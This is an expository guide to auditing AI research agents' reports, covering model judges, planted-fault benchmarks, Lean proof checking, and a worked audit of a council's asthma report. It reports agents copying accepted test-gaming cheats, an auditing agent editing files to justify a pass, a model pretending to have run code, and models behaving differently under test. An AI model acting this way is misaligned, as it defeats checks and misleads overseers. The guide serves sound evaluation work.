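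## Can another model or a proof checker verify the report?

Rating reports by hand is slow, and one person's verdict is unreliable. A model judge is much cheaper, but it is only worth using if it notices the reports' faults. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) spent $0.50 to $1 per report on a full evaluation with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

### From report to score

An automated source check splits the report into claims, compares each claim with the pages cited for it, and combines the results into a score.

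The first step is harder than it sounds, because many claims have no citation of their own. Suppose the council's report says that hospitals admitted 500 asthma patients in the year before the zone opened, citing a bulletin, and that admissions then fell by 12 per cent, citing a study. A page later it adds, without a citation, that there were 60 fewer admissions. A program that looks only at cited sentences would skip this claim. DEER has a model find the earlier sentences that a claim depends on, and then applies this rule:

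Sources to check = sources cited in the sentence + sources cited in the earlier sentences it depends on

The program would therefore check the 60 against both the bulletin and the study. Neither contains that number, so the judge also has to multiply 500 by 12 per cent. If the model picks the wrong earlier sentences, the judge will check the wrong pages.

DEER compares a claim with sources only if the claim has a citation or its support appears elsewhere in the report. It skips structural remarks, unverifiable statements, and claims with no identifiable support. The share of checked claims that passed therefore doesn't show how many unsupported claims the report contains.

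With GPT-5-mini, the program found up to 92 per cent of the claims, though this figure also came from a model judge. It was worse at sorting the claims into types, with an F1 score of 69 out of 100 (F1 falls with both misses and false alarms). For judging whether the sources supported the claims, the best F1 score was 92. It dropped to 87 when the program gave the judge only passages retrieved from the sources to save money.

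An F1 score of 92 is less impressive if most of the claims are supported. If 85 per cent of them are, and F1 measures how well the judge identifies supported claims, a judge that marked every claim as supported would also score 92.

*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar check in its evaluation suite, DeepEval. The check groups claims by link so that it fetches each page only once. If the link fails, or the top of the page is about another subject, it records an error and stops. Otherwise, it looks for support for each claim. Stopping early saves money, but a useful page with an unhelpful opening can fail before the judge reaches the relevant passage.

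The last step, averaging the scores, can hide the results of the earlier steps. DEER averages seven scores, five of which cover matters such as structure, style and analysis. GPT-5 without web access and Claude Opus 4.5's research agent got similar overall scores, 5.88 and 5.99 out of 10, but their scores for the integrity of their information were 2.11 and 6.04. A requester should look at the integrity score separately.

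### How closely do judges agree with experts?

Wang, Ming and colleagues first asked AI judges to give each report a single rating on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with people less than 60 per cent of the time, tending to decide that a report was good overall and then overlook its errors. Narrower tasks worked better, and the table shows how often the two models together agreed with people.

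| Subject | The judge's task | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Answer ten yes-or-no questions | 98.3 |
| Depth of analysis | Compare two reports | 92.5 |
| Missing citations | List the claims without a proper source | 85.9 |
| Consistency | List the contradictions | 82 |

For coverage of the question, the figure was 100 per cent, but this seems to mean only that people always agreed with at least one of the two judges, which is a lenient test. Agreement was lowest where the judge had to find the faults itself and highest for presentation, which has little bearing on reliability. Gemini 2.5 Pro's own reports ranked last among the 17 systems for presentation and first for consistency.

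Han and colleagues had experts rate 45 reports, with two experts per report, and compared their ratings with those of five model judges. The table shows how the results changed as the researchers added to the judges' instructions. The last column measures agreement the same way as the Melbourne study of human raters, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Instructions | Correlation with experts | Agreement of one judge with another |
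|---|---|---|
| Rate the report overall | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Add general headings | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Add 101 detailed criteria | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Add an expert's notes on the topic | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The correlation between two experts was 0.81. The detailed criteria did not make the judges agree more with the experts, and the judges agreed with each other less than they did without criteria. The notes, which listed what a good report on the specific question should contain, improved both kinds of agreement. A council that asks an agent about asthma because it has no expert will struggle to write such notes.

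### Which planted faults do judges miss?

Agreement with people is an imperfect test, because the people may miss the same errors. For *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) instead took logs and reports from research agents and had a model add one error to each, such as a wrong citation or an invented finding, while leaving everything else unchanged. Two people then confirmed that the error was only in the altered version. This produced 472 pairs of original and altered versions, with 17 types of error.

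Fourteen judges scored the two versions separately. A judge passed if it gave the original a higher score. These are the percentages of pairs that some of them got right, including the best in each column:

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.1 | 34.8 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
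| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 3.8 | 14.5 |

These results count a tie as a miss, so a low figure may mean that the judge usually gave both versions the same score, rather than that it preferred the faulty one. A judge scoring at random would get 50 per cent only if it never gave equal scores, so it would be wrong to call most of these results worse than chance.

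Judges were better at detecting a badly chosen tool than a badly supported claim. GPT-5.4 correctly judged 10 of the 11 pairs involving a wrong tool, but only 20 of the 54 in which the agent credited a claim to the wrong source or stated something that no source contained. In the final reports, 83 pairs involved wrong citations, fabrications or conclusions without enough evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex correctly judged 43 of them, more than any other judge, and Claude Opus 4.7 31.

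Showing the judge one passage at a time raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on final reports from 38 to 55 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5 to 57 per cent. Both models had a list of criteria to score. When the researchers asked Gemini for one overall score per passage instead, its accuracy was only 23 per cent. But Qwen3-32B did worse with the list when judging single steps of an agent's reasoning (21 against 34 per cent).

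Some faults, such as a gradual drift away from the question, are visible only in the whole document, and judges caught these better when they saw all of it. A careful check would therefore look at both the whole document and its parts.

REFLECT's results look much worse than DEER's F1 score of 92, but the tasks differ. DEER's judge received claims in batches of 20, with their sources, and answered one narrow question about each. REFLECT's judges had to notice a fault themselves and lower a quality score because of it. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. Each planted fault was confined to one place, whereas a real error often affects several parts of a report. The judges date from May 2026 or earlier.

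### When the judge and the writer are related

A second model adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes, and a judge built on the same model that wrote the report may well do so. If that model confuses emergency visits with hospital admissions, it could cite a study of visits for a claim about admissions and then approve the citation when checking the report. DeepEval uses judges from two companies partly to avoid relying on one model's biases.

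The published scores are only weak evidence of how much this matters. The three highest averages in *LiveResearchBench* went to systems running on GPT-5, which was also one of the two judges and had drafted the coverage checklists. But GPT-5 may simply have written the best reports. In DEER, where GPT-5.2 judged the writing, GPT-5 got the highest overall score when it could reason and search, but the lowest of four models when it could do neither. This suggests that judges don't automatically favour models from their own family, though a judge can be fair on average and still miss mistakes typical of those models.

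A better test would be to plant the same faults in reports by several models and see whether each judge misses more of them in reports by models related to it. Until someone runs that test, a requester who can choose the judge should use one from a different developer than the model that wrote the report, and check some of its approvals by hand.

### What agents learn from each other's accepted work

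In a team, a reviewer's decisions can also affect what the other agents do next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in November with 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

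When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a record containing an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The effect depended on the model. In another experiment, seeing one accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44 to 96 per cent for Luna and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. Luna's 44 per cent rate without any example seems to come from a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When that sentence was added for agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared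 with 4 of 68 team agents without it.

Vaid then replaced the automatic check with a reviewer that read the code. The reviewer ran on Luna, the same model that had cheated, and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, so a model can catch the kind of misconduct it commits itself. But these cheats were fairly blatant, and a factual misconception that the writer and reviewer share would be harder to catch.

Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who saw the reviewed cheats (34 per cent) went on to cheat. That is well above the 7 per cent who cheated alone, but below the 44 per cent who cheated with no example when they knew how acceptance worked, so it is unclear how much of the cheating came from seeing the rejected code. The experiments that changed only the label are more informative. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so most still copied a method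 they knew had been penalized.

Warnings from honest teammates worked best early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82 per cent when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted.

All these tasks involved programming, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But a research team could have a similar weakness. Suppose the council's agents know that a program accepts any citation whose link opens. If one agent cites a live page that doesn't support its claim, the others can see that this works and may copy it. The council could reduce the risk by having the reviewer open the sources before accepting a draft, much as Vaid recommends hidden tests for code. It could also keep rejected drafts out of the shared notes, although nobody has tested whether this stops the copying.

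### What does a Lean check guarantee?

A proof checker verifies the logic of an argument instead of estimating whether it is sound. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, theorems and proofs, and new proofs can build on its large library of verified mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step. Slides by Lean's chief architect, titled *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), add that users can export a proof and check it independently.

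If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents this as an answer to the old problem that no researcher can personally verify every result.

The guarantee holds only if the kernel is correct and the code contains no shortcuts. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a past bug that affected the kernel's ability to reject false proofs. An independent checker reduces this risk. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes two such shortcuts. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will still accept everything built on it. Some commands hand part of the checking to the compiler, a larger program that the reader then has to trust. A search of the code can find both.

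No such search can show that the formal statement is the one the author meant to prove. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the code defines "prime" so that it includes every odd number. Lean will accept a proof because every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers, but this doesn't prove the intended claim about primes. A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which is still far less work than reading the proof. A model could help compare the statement with the paper, but it would have the same weaknesses as other model judges.

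On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, and it withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, as Xena points out.

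A paper with "some Lean code" may not have a Lean proof of its main result. In a passage from the same post, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that for around 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. A reader who assumed that the code verified the main result would therefore have been wrong about one time in eight. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more.

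In December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but readers still have to rely on the written arguments for that claim.

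A correct proof can also appear in a paper with other faults. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported that in August experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over its mathematics papers. The company replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and would make small updates. A proof checker does not check whether a paper credits earlier work properly, so the reader has to go through the paper's references, as with any other report.

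### What else can a program check?

Most reports have no formal proof, but a simple program can still check parts of them without a model's judgement:

| Part of the report | What a program can confirm | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations | The words appear on the cited page | Whether the author meant them as the report implies |
| Arithmetic | Totals and percentages follow from the stated numbers | Whether those numbers are right |
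| Data analysis | The code gives the reported results when rerun | Whether the analysis answers the question |
| Reference list | Every citation has an entry, and every entry a citation | Whether the source supports the claim |

The program checks each quotation by searching the saved page for the exact words, after standardizing spaces and quotation marks. A matching quotation can still mislead if the author was describing a view in order to reject it.

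Arithmetic checks can expose errors even without the source. If the council's report says that admissions fell by 12 per cent, from 500 to 440, the program can confirm the percentage. If it says that admissions fell at 40 per cent of eight hospitals, something is wrong, because three out of eight is 37.5 per cent and four is 50. But the program needs to know which numbers belong together, and a model that extracts them can get this wrong.

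A program that reruns the code should start from the original data in a clean copy of the software, so that it can't pick up results left over from the agent's session. It should then compare the new output with every number in the text. Analyses that use random numbers need a fixed starting value (a seed) or a stated margin for differences, because their results can vary slightly between runs even when nothing is wrong.

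DeepEval uses model judges to match citations with references, although ordinary code could do this for a numbered list and would give the same answer every time. It makes sense to run the checks that code can do first, and to reserve the judges, and the people who check them, for questions of meaning.

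## How would a full audit of one report be carried out?

Suppose the council wants someone to audit the agent's report before it decides whether to keep its low-emission zone. Each check so far targets one kind of fault. An audit puts the checks in order, so that the checker spends the most time on the claims that matter most. Most of the steps below come from published work or ordinary statistics, but their order, the numbers of runs and the rules for failing a claim are a new proposal, and nobody has tested the whole procedure.

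### The records to ask for

A finished report leaves out much of what a checker needs. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model check papers by two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four flaws, including reporting only the experiments that came out well. The model was right 51 per cent of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74 per cent of the time when it also had the logs and code. Some of the papers also did not mention that the system had used only part of the data or had made up its own.

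The council should therefore ask for these records before anyone starts checking:

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The full request, instructions and model version | A stated hope or one-sided instruction |
| The plan, with its decision rule and date | A test that changed after the results came in |
| Queries and the results they returned | Contrary evidence the agent never looked for |
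| Saved copies of the pages opened | What each page contained at the time |
| Rejected sources, with reasons | Stricter standards for one side |
| Code, data and all outputs | Results missing from the report |
| Drafts | The point at which a caveat disappeared |
| A link from each claim to a passage | Claims without support |

Much of this list comes from *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026). Their auditing program, MechEvalAgent, takes the prompts, plan, code, data, code walkthrough and report as input. In an introduction to the program, Bai argues that the record should include detours, because they show whether the agent revised its hypotheses when results contradicted them. The passage links come from Rasheed and colleagues. This section adds the drafts and the reasons for rejecting sources.

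The software that runs the agent should write the logs, because an agent can describe a tool call that it never made. Some records will still be missing. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, examined 188 sets of code and results from one automated research system and could not audit 92 of them, mostly because data or trained models were unavailable. They counted these as unverifiable, not as wrong. The council's checker should do the same, and should not count an unverifiable claim as support for the conclusion.

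### Scoring the links and the process

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how easily a reader can audit a report:

- Provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to a source ÷ all claims
- Provenance soundness = claim-citation pairs in which the source supports the claim ÷ all pairs
- Contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the report mentions ÷ all conflicts between its sources
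- Audit effort = average minutes an expert needs to check one claim

In the paper's example, an agent uses four sources to make three claims about whether retrieving documents makes a model's answers more accurate. Only one of the three claims has a complete path (0.33), one citation in four supports its claim (0.25), and the report mentions neither of two conflicts (0). A version of the report with explicit links scores 1 on all three measures.

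They want agents to record contradictions because a summary can blend papers for and against a treatment into one cautious sentence. The reader then can't tell which source disagreed or why the agent discounted it. A "contradicts" link keeps the disagreement visible. But the measure counts only conflicts among sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that never looked for opposing studies could get a perfect score. The checker should also count any conflicts found later in the audit.

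*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) scores the agent's steps instead. An expert writes a list of yes-or-no questions about the task, and a model judge answers them from the whole trajectory. For the council, one question could be "Did the agent search for studies that found no effect?" The compliance score is the share of yes answers, and the expert can give more weight to questions about riskier omissions.

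They tested agents running on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini. One task was to add up the points that older drivers scored in one Formula One race. GPT-4.1 got the right total but added the points itself when it should have used a calculator or code. This lowered its score from 100 to 92 per cent, or to 84 per cent when weighted. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest weighted score, 97 per cent, but got the answer wrong. o3-mini scored 25 per cent, chose the wrong race and made it look as if it had run code when it had not.

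Across 15 questions from the GAIA test, o3-mini followed far fewer of the required steps than GPT-4.1-mini but answered six questions correctly, while GPT-4.1-mini answered five. The study is small, but it's enough to show that a compliance score can't replace checking the answer. An auditor can use the score to find skipped steps.

### Check every claim the conclusion needs

From here on, all figures for the council's report are invented. The report makes 160 factual claims and cites sources for 150 of them, so its coverage is at most 94 per cent. Some claims have several sources, which gives 200 claim-citation pairs. The report concludes that the zone "very likely" reduced asthma admissions, with a probability of 85 per cent.

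*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) rates the importance of claims from 1 to 5. Removing a claim rated 5 would break the report's main conclusion, and removing one rated 4 would substantially weaken it. The council's audit covers every claim rated 4 or 5. Two people list these claims separately before opening any sources, and the checker works from the combined list. The claims include unstated assumptions, such as hospitals recording asthma the same way throughout. Here the list has eight claims, with 12 pairs between them.

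Even experts can miss errors at this step. Huang and colleagues asked specialists, mostly doctoral students, to check claims from AI research reports in their own fields. The answers to 143 of the claims were already known, and 120 of these contained planted errors. The specialists judged only 60.8 per cent of the 143 correctly. Since only 23 were true, at least 33 of the 56 mistakes were false claims that the specialists accepted.

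The specialists then reviewed verdicts and reasons from three checking programs, one after another, and their accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent. Some of the gain may come from looking at the same claims again. But when a program was wrong about a claim that a specialist had judged correctly, the specialist usually didn't change the answer. The council's checker should likewise judge each pair before seeing a program's verdict.

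Nine of the 12 pairs hold up, two hold up in part and one fails. The most serious fault is in the claim of a 12 per cent fall in admissions, which the hospital study found only in children under five.

### Sample the rest

The other 188 pairs cover background, such as the history of the zone. After the agent has delivered the report, the checker numbers these pairs and lets a random-number generator choose 59. If 5 per cent of the pairs were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 good ones would be:

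0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048, or 4.8 per cent

A clean sample would therefore be surprising if the error rate were 5 per cent or more. In the usual terms, it supports an error rate below about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The number of pairs needed depends on the rate the checker wants to rule out:

| Error rate to rule out (%) | Clean pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14 |
| 10 | 29 |
| 5 | 59 |
| 1 | 299 |

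These numbers apply to a very long list. If the list has only 188 pairs, finding no errors in a sample of 59 rules out eight or more errors in the whole list, but there could still be up to seven.

The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every bad pair. A checker who catches 80 per cent of them needs 74 clean pairs to support the same claim, and one who catches 60 per cent needs 99. A colleague can measure the catch rate by secretly adding some bad pairs to the batch. Huang and colleagues made a quarter of their items hidden tests, and *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) uses corrupted claims in the same way to test auditing programs.

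Few agents' reports would produce a sample with no errors. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, the best model's citations supported their claims 77 per cent of the time. At that rate, the chance that all 59 pairs would be good is about one in five million. The sample is more often useful for estimating the error rate. In the council's report, six of the 59 pairs fail, so the error rate among the 188 is probably between 5 and 20 per cent. The council can pay for someone to check the other 129 or mark the background sections as unverified.

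None of this shows whether the most important claim is correct. If the checker had drawn 59 pairs from all 200, the chance of including the pair behind the 12 per cent figure would have been only 29.5 per cent. The chance of including all 12 pairs that the conclusion depends on would have been less than one in a million. A report with one bad pair in 200 has an error rate of only 0.5 per cent, but its conclusion could depend on that pair.

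### Trace the sources and run the question again

The 12 important pairs cite nine pages. The checker traces these pages back to four origins and grades each page, for instance with the Admiralty scheme's letter and number. All five pages that give the 12 per cent figure lead back to the same hospital study, so the report should state that the evidence for the size of the fall comes from one study.

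The checker next runs the paired-request test, which compares an agent's verdicts when the requester hopes for opposite results. In its original request, the council said it hoped the zone had worked. The checker runs that request 20 times on the saved pages, then 20 times with the opposite hope and 20 times with none. The agent concludes that the zone worked in 14, 5 and 11 runs respectively. The gap of 45 percentage points between the two hopes is too large to put down to chance, so the council can't rely on the agent's verdict and has to reach its own from the evidence.

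Five more runs start from a rival hypothesis, that a mild winter caused the fall, and can search the web freely. They are meant to find evidence that the original run missed, so a few are enough. One finds weather records showing that the comparison cities had a colder winter. The checker adds this to a matrix of hypotheses and evidence, as in ACH.

### Compare the verdict with the results

The checker now reruns the agent's code and reads it. Bai and colleagues describe an agent that reported a score of 0.66 for its method. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it checked this result, because the original code had used only the first 20 examples and the agent had not mentioned this. Reading the code matters even when the numbers match. Of the 96 cases that Shen and colleagues could audit, 33 reproduced their reported results, but in eight of those the code differed from what the report described.

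The checker can reproduce the council's numbers. Before reading the conclusion, they apply the decision rule in the agent's plan, which requires a significantly larger fall than in the comparison cities. The fall was 5 percentage points larger, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 1 point smaller to 11 points larger, so the rule is not met. The weather records further weaken the comparison. The council can rely on the fall among children under five, but not on the description of the zone's effect as "very likely".

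The report's forecasts have to wait. Suppose it gives an 80 per cent chance that admissions will stay below 450 next winter. The council writes down now which figures will settle this and who will decide. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) recommends similar precautions for agents' discoveries, with an approved registration and a sealed evaluator before anyone collects evidence. A common way to score the forecast afterwards is the Brier score:

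Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it doesn't, so this one will score 0.04 or 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. One report contains too few forecasts to judge an agent, so the council should pool scores from many reports.

### What the audit costs

These are rough estimates for the council's report:

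| Step | Basis | Hours | Model cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect records, list important claims | Published, with new rules | 2 | – |
| Check 12 important pairs | Published | 5 | – |
| Check 59 other pairs | Standard statistics | 1.5–5 | 12–68 |
| Trace origins | Intelligence practice | 2 | – |
| 60 runs with different hopes | Published | 2 | 120 |
| 5 runs with a rival hypothesis | New | 1 | 10 |
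| Rerun code, apply decision rule | Published | 2 | – |
| Score forecasts | Standard statistics | 1 | – |
| Total | | 16.5–20 | 142–198 |

The time for the important pairs comes from Huang and colleagues, who needed over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each. Simpler checks can be much faster. In *AgentHop* (2026), reviewers with a guide prepared by GPT-5.4 took a median of 88 seconds per item. At that speed, 59 pairs take about an hour and a half. At five minutes each, they take about five hours. For the code, people in the study by Bai and colleagues spent an average of 2.2 hours per evaluation.

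The model costs assume $2 per research run, which could easily be wrong. The 419 sessions in one experiment in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* cost $54.27, or about 13 cents each, but those were small tasks, and a long web search uses far more text.

A program could check all 200 pairs for less than an expert would charge. Huang and colleagues' program, using GPT-4.1, cost $1.16 per claim and was right 83 per cent of the time. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76 per cent. Checking the whole report would therefore cost $232 or $42, but even the more expensive version would get about 33 of the 200 pairs wrong. The program is better used to give the checker a second opinion, which the $12–68 in the table would cover.

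MechEvalAgent usually checked an agent's work in under half an hour. It found 67 of the 87 faults that human reviewers found, plus 51 that they missed. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each output, so the comparison is less independent than it could be. Still, the reviewers found 20 faults that MechEvalAgent missed, which is a good reason to keep a person involved.

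Rasheed and colleagues say that checking a report should take far less effort than producing it. No human audit can meet that standard if the agent wrote the report in 20 minutes. It is fairer to compare the audit time with the weeks a person might have needed to do the research.

Not every report deserves 20 hours. *Clarus* (2026), a proposal for networks of research agents, recommends stricter audits for riskier tasks because audits bring costs, delays and mistakes of their own. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, takes a similar principle from fields such as aviation: the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse. For the council, that could mean three versions:

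| | Light | Standard | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for | Background reading | A decision the council can reverse | A decision that could endanger people |
| Important pairs | All, against the cited source | All, against other research too | All, by two people separately |
| Other pairs | 14 | 59 | All |
| Runs with different hopes | None | 20 per request | 50 per request |
| Rival hypotheses | None | One, 5 runs | Several, chosen by an expert |
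| Data analysis | Compare verdict with results | Rerun and read the code | Write new code independently |
| Hours | About 4 | 17–20 | About 50 |

Even the light version of the audit covers every claim that the conclusion depends on. If there isn't time for that, it is more honest to treat the report as a list of sources to read.

### Could agents learn to pass the audit?

If developers train agents on audit scores, the agents may learn to satisfy the checklist without doing better research. An agent could run a superficial search for contrary evidence and ignore the results, or word its important claims so vaguely that almost any source would support them.

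Some of this learning would be welcome. An agent that learns to link each claim to a supporting passage has become more reliable, provided someone reads the passages. The danger is greatest for steps that an agent can perform without using the result, such as searching for contrary studies. The checker should look at what the agent did with the studies it found, not just at whether it searched. Changing some of the checklist questions between audits and keeping the planted errors secret also helps.

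An auditing agent can be unreliable too. In early trials, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was auditing to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and tracked every change. The council should give any auditing program a read-only copy of the files.

### What if the model recognises the test?

A model may also behave better when it detects a test. Navaie warns that an advanced model could hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, so a pass may itself be a sign of deception. In the council's audit, an agent might have followed the requester's hopes in the original but ignore them in the reruns because the requests look like an experiment.

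The checks on citations, origins and code avoid most of this problem because they examine a report that the agent has already written. They work best if the agent can't tell in advance which reports the council will audit. If the agent behaves well on every report because any of them might be audited, the council has achieved its aim.

The agent is more likely to recognize the reruns as tests. The checker can make them look ordinary by using the council's normal account, wording and tools, and by starting each in a new session. The checker can also repeat the exact original request. Suppose that over 30 audits, the delivered reports matched what the requester hoped to hear 25 times, but repeats of the same requests did so only half the time. Either the agent treats the reruns differently or something else has changed, such as the model version or the pages it can find. Until the council knows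 which, it should not count a small shift in the reruns as evidence that the original report was free of sycophancy.
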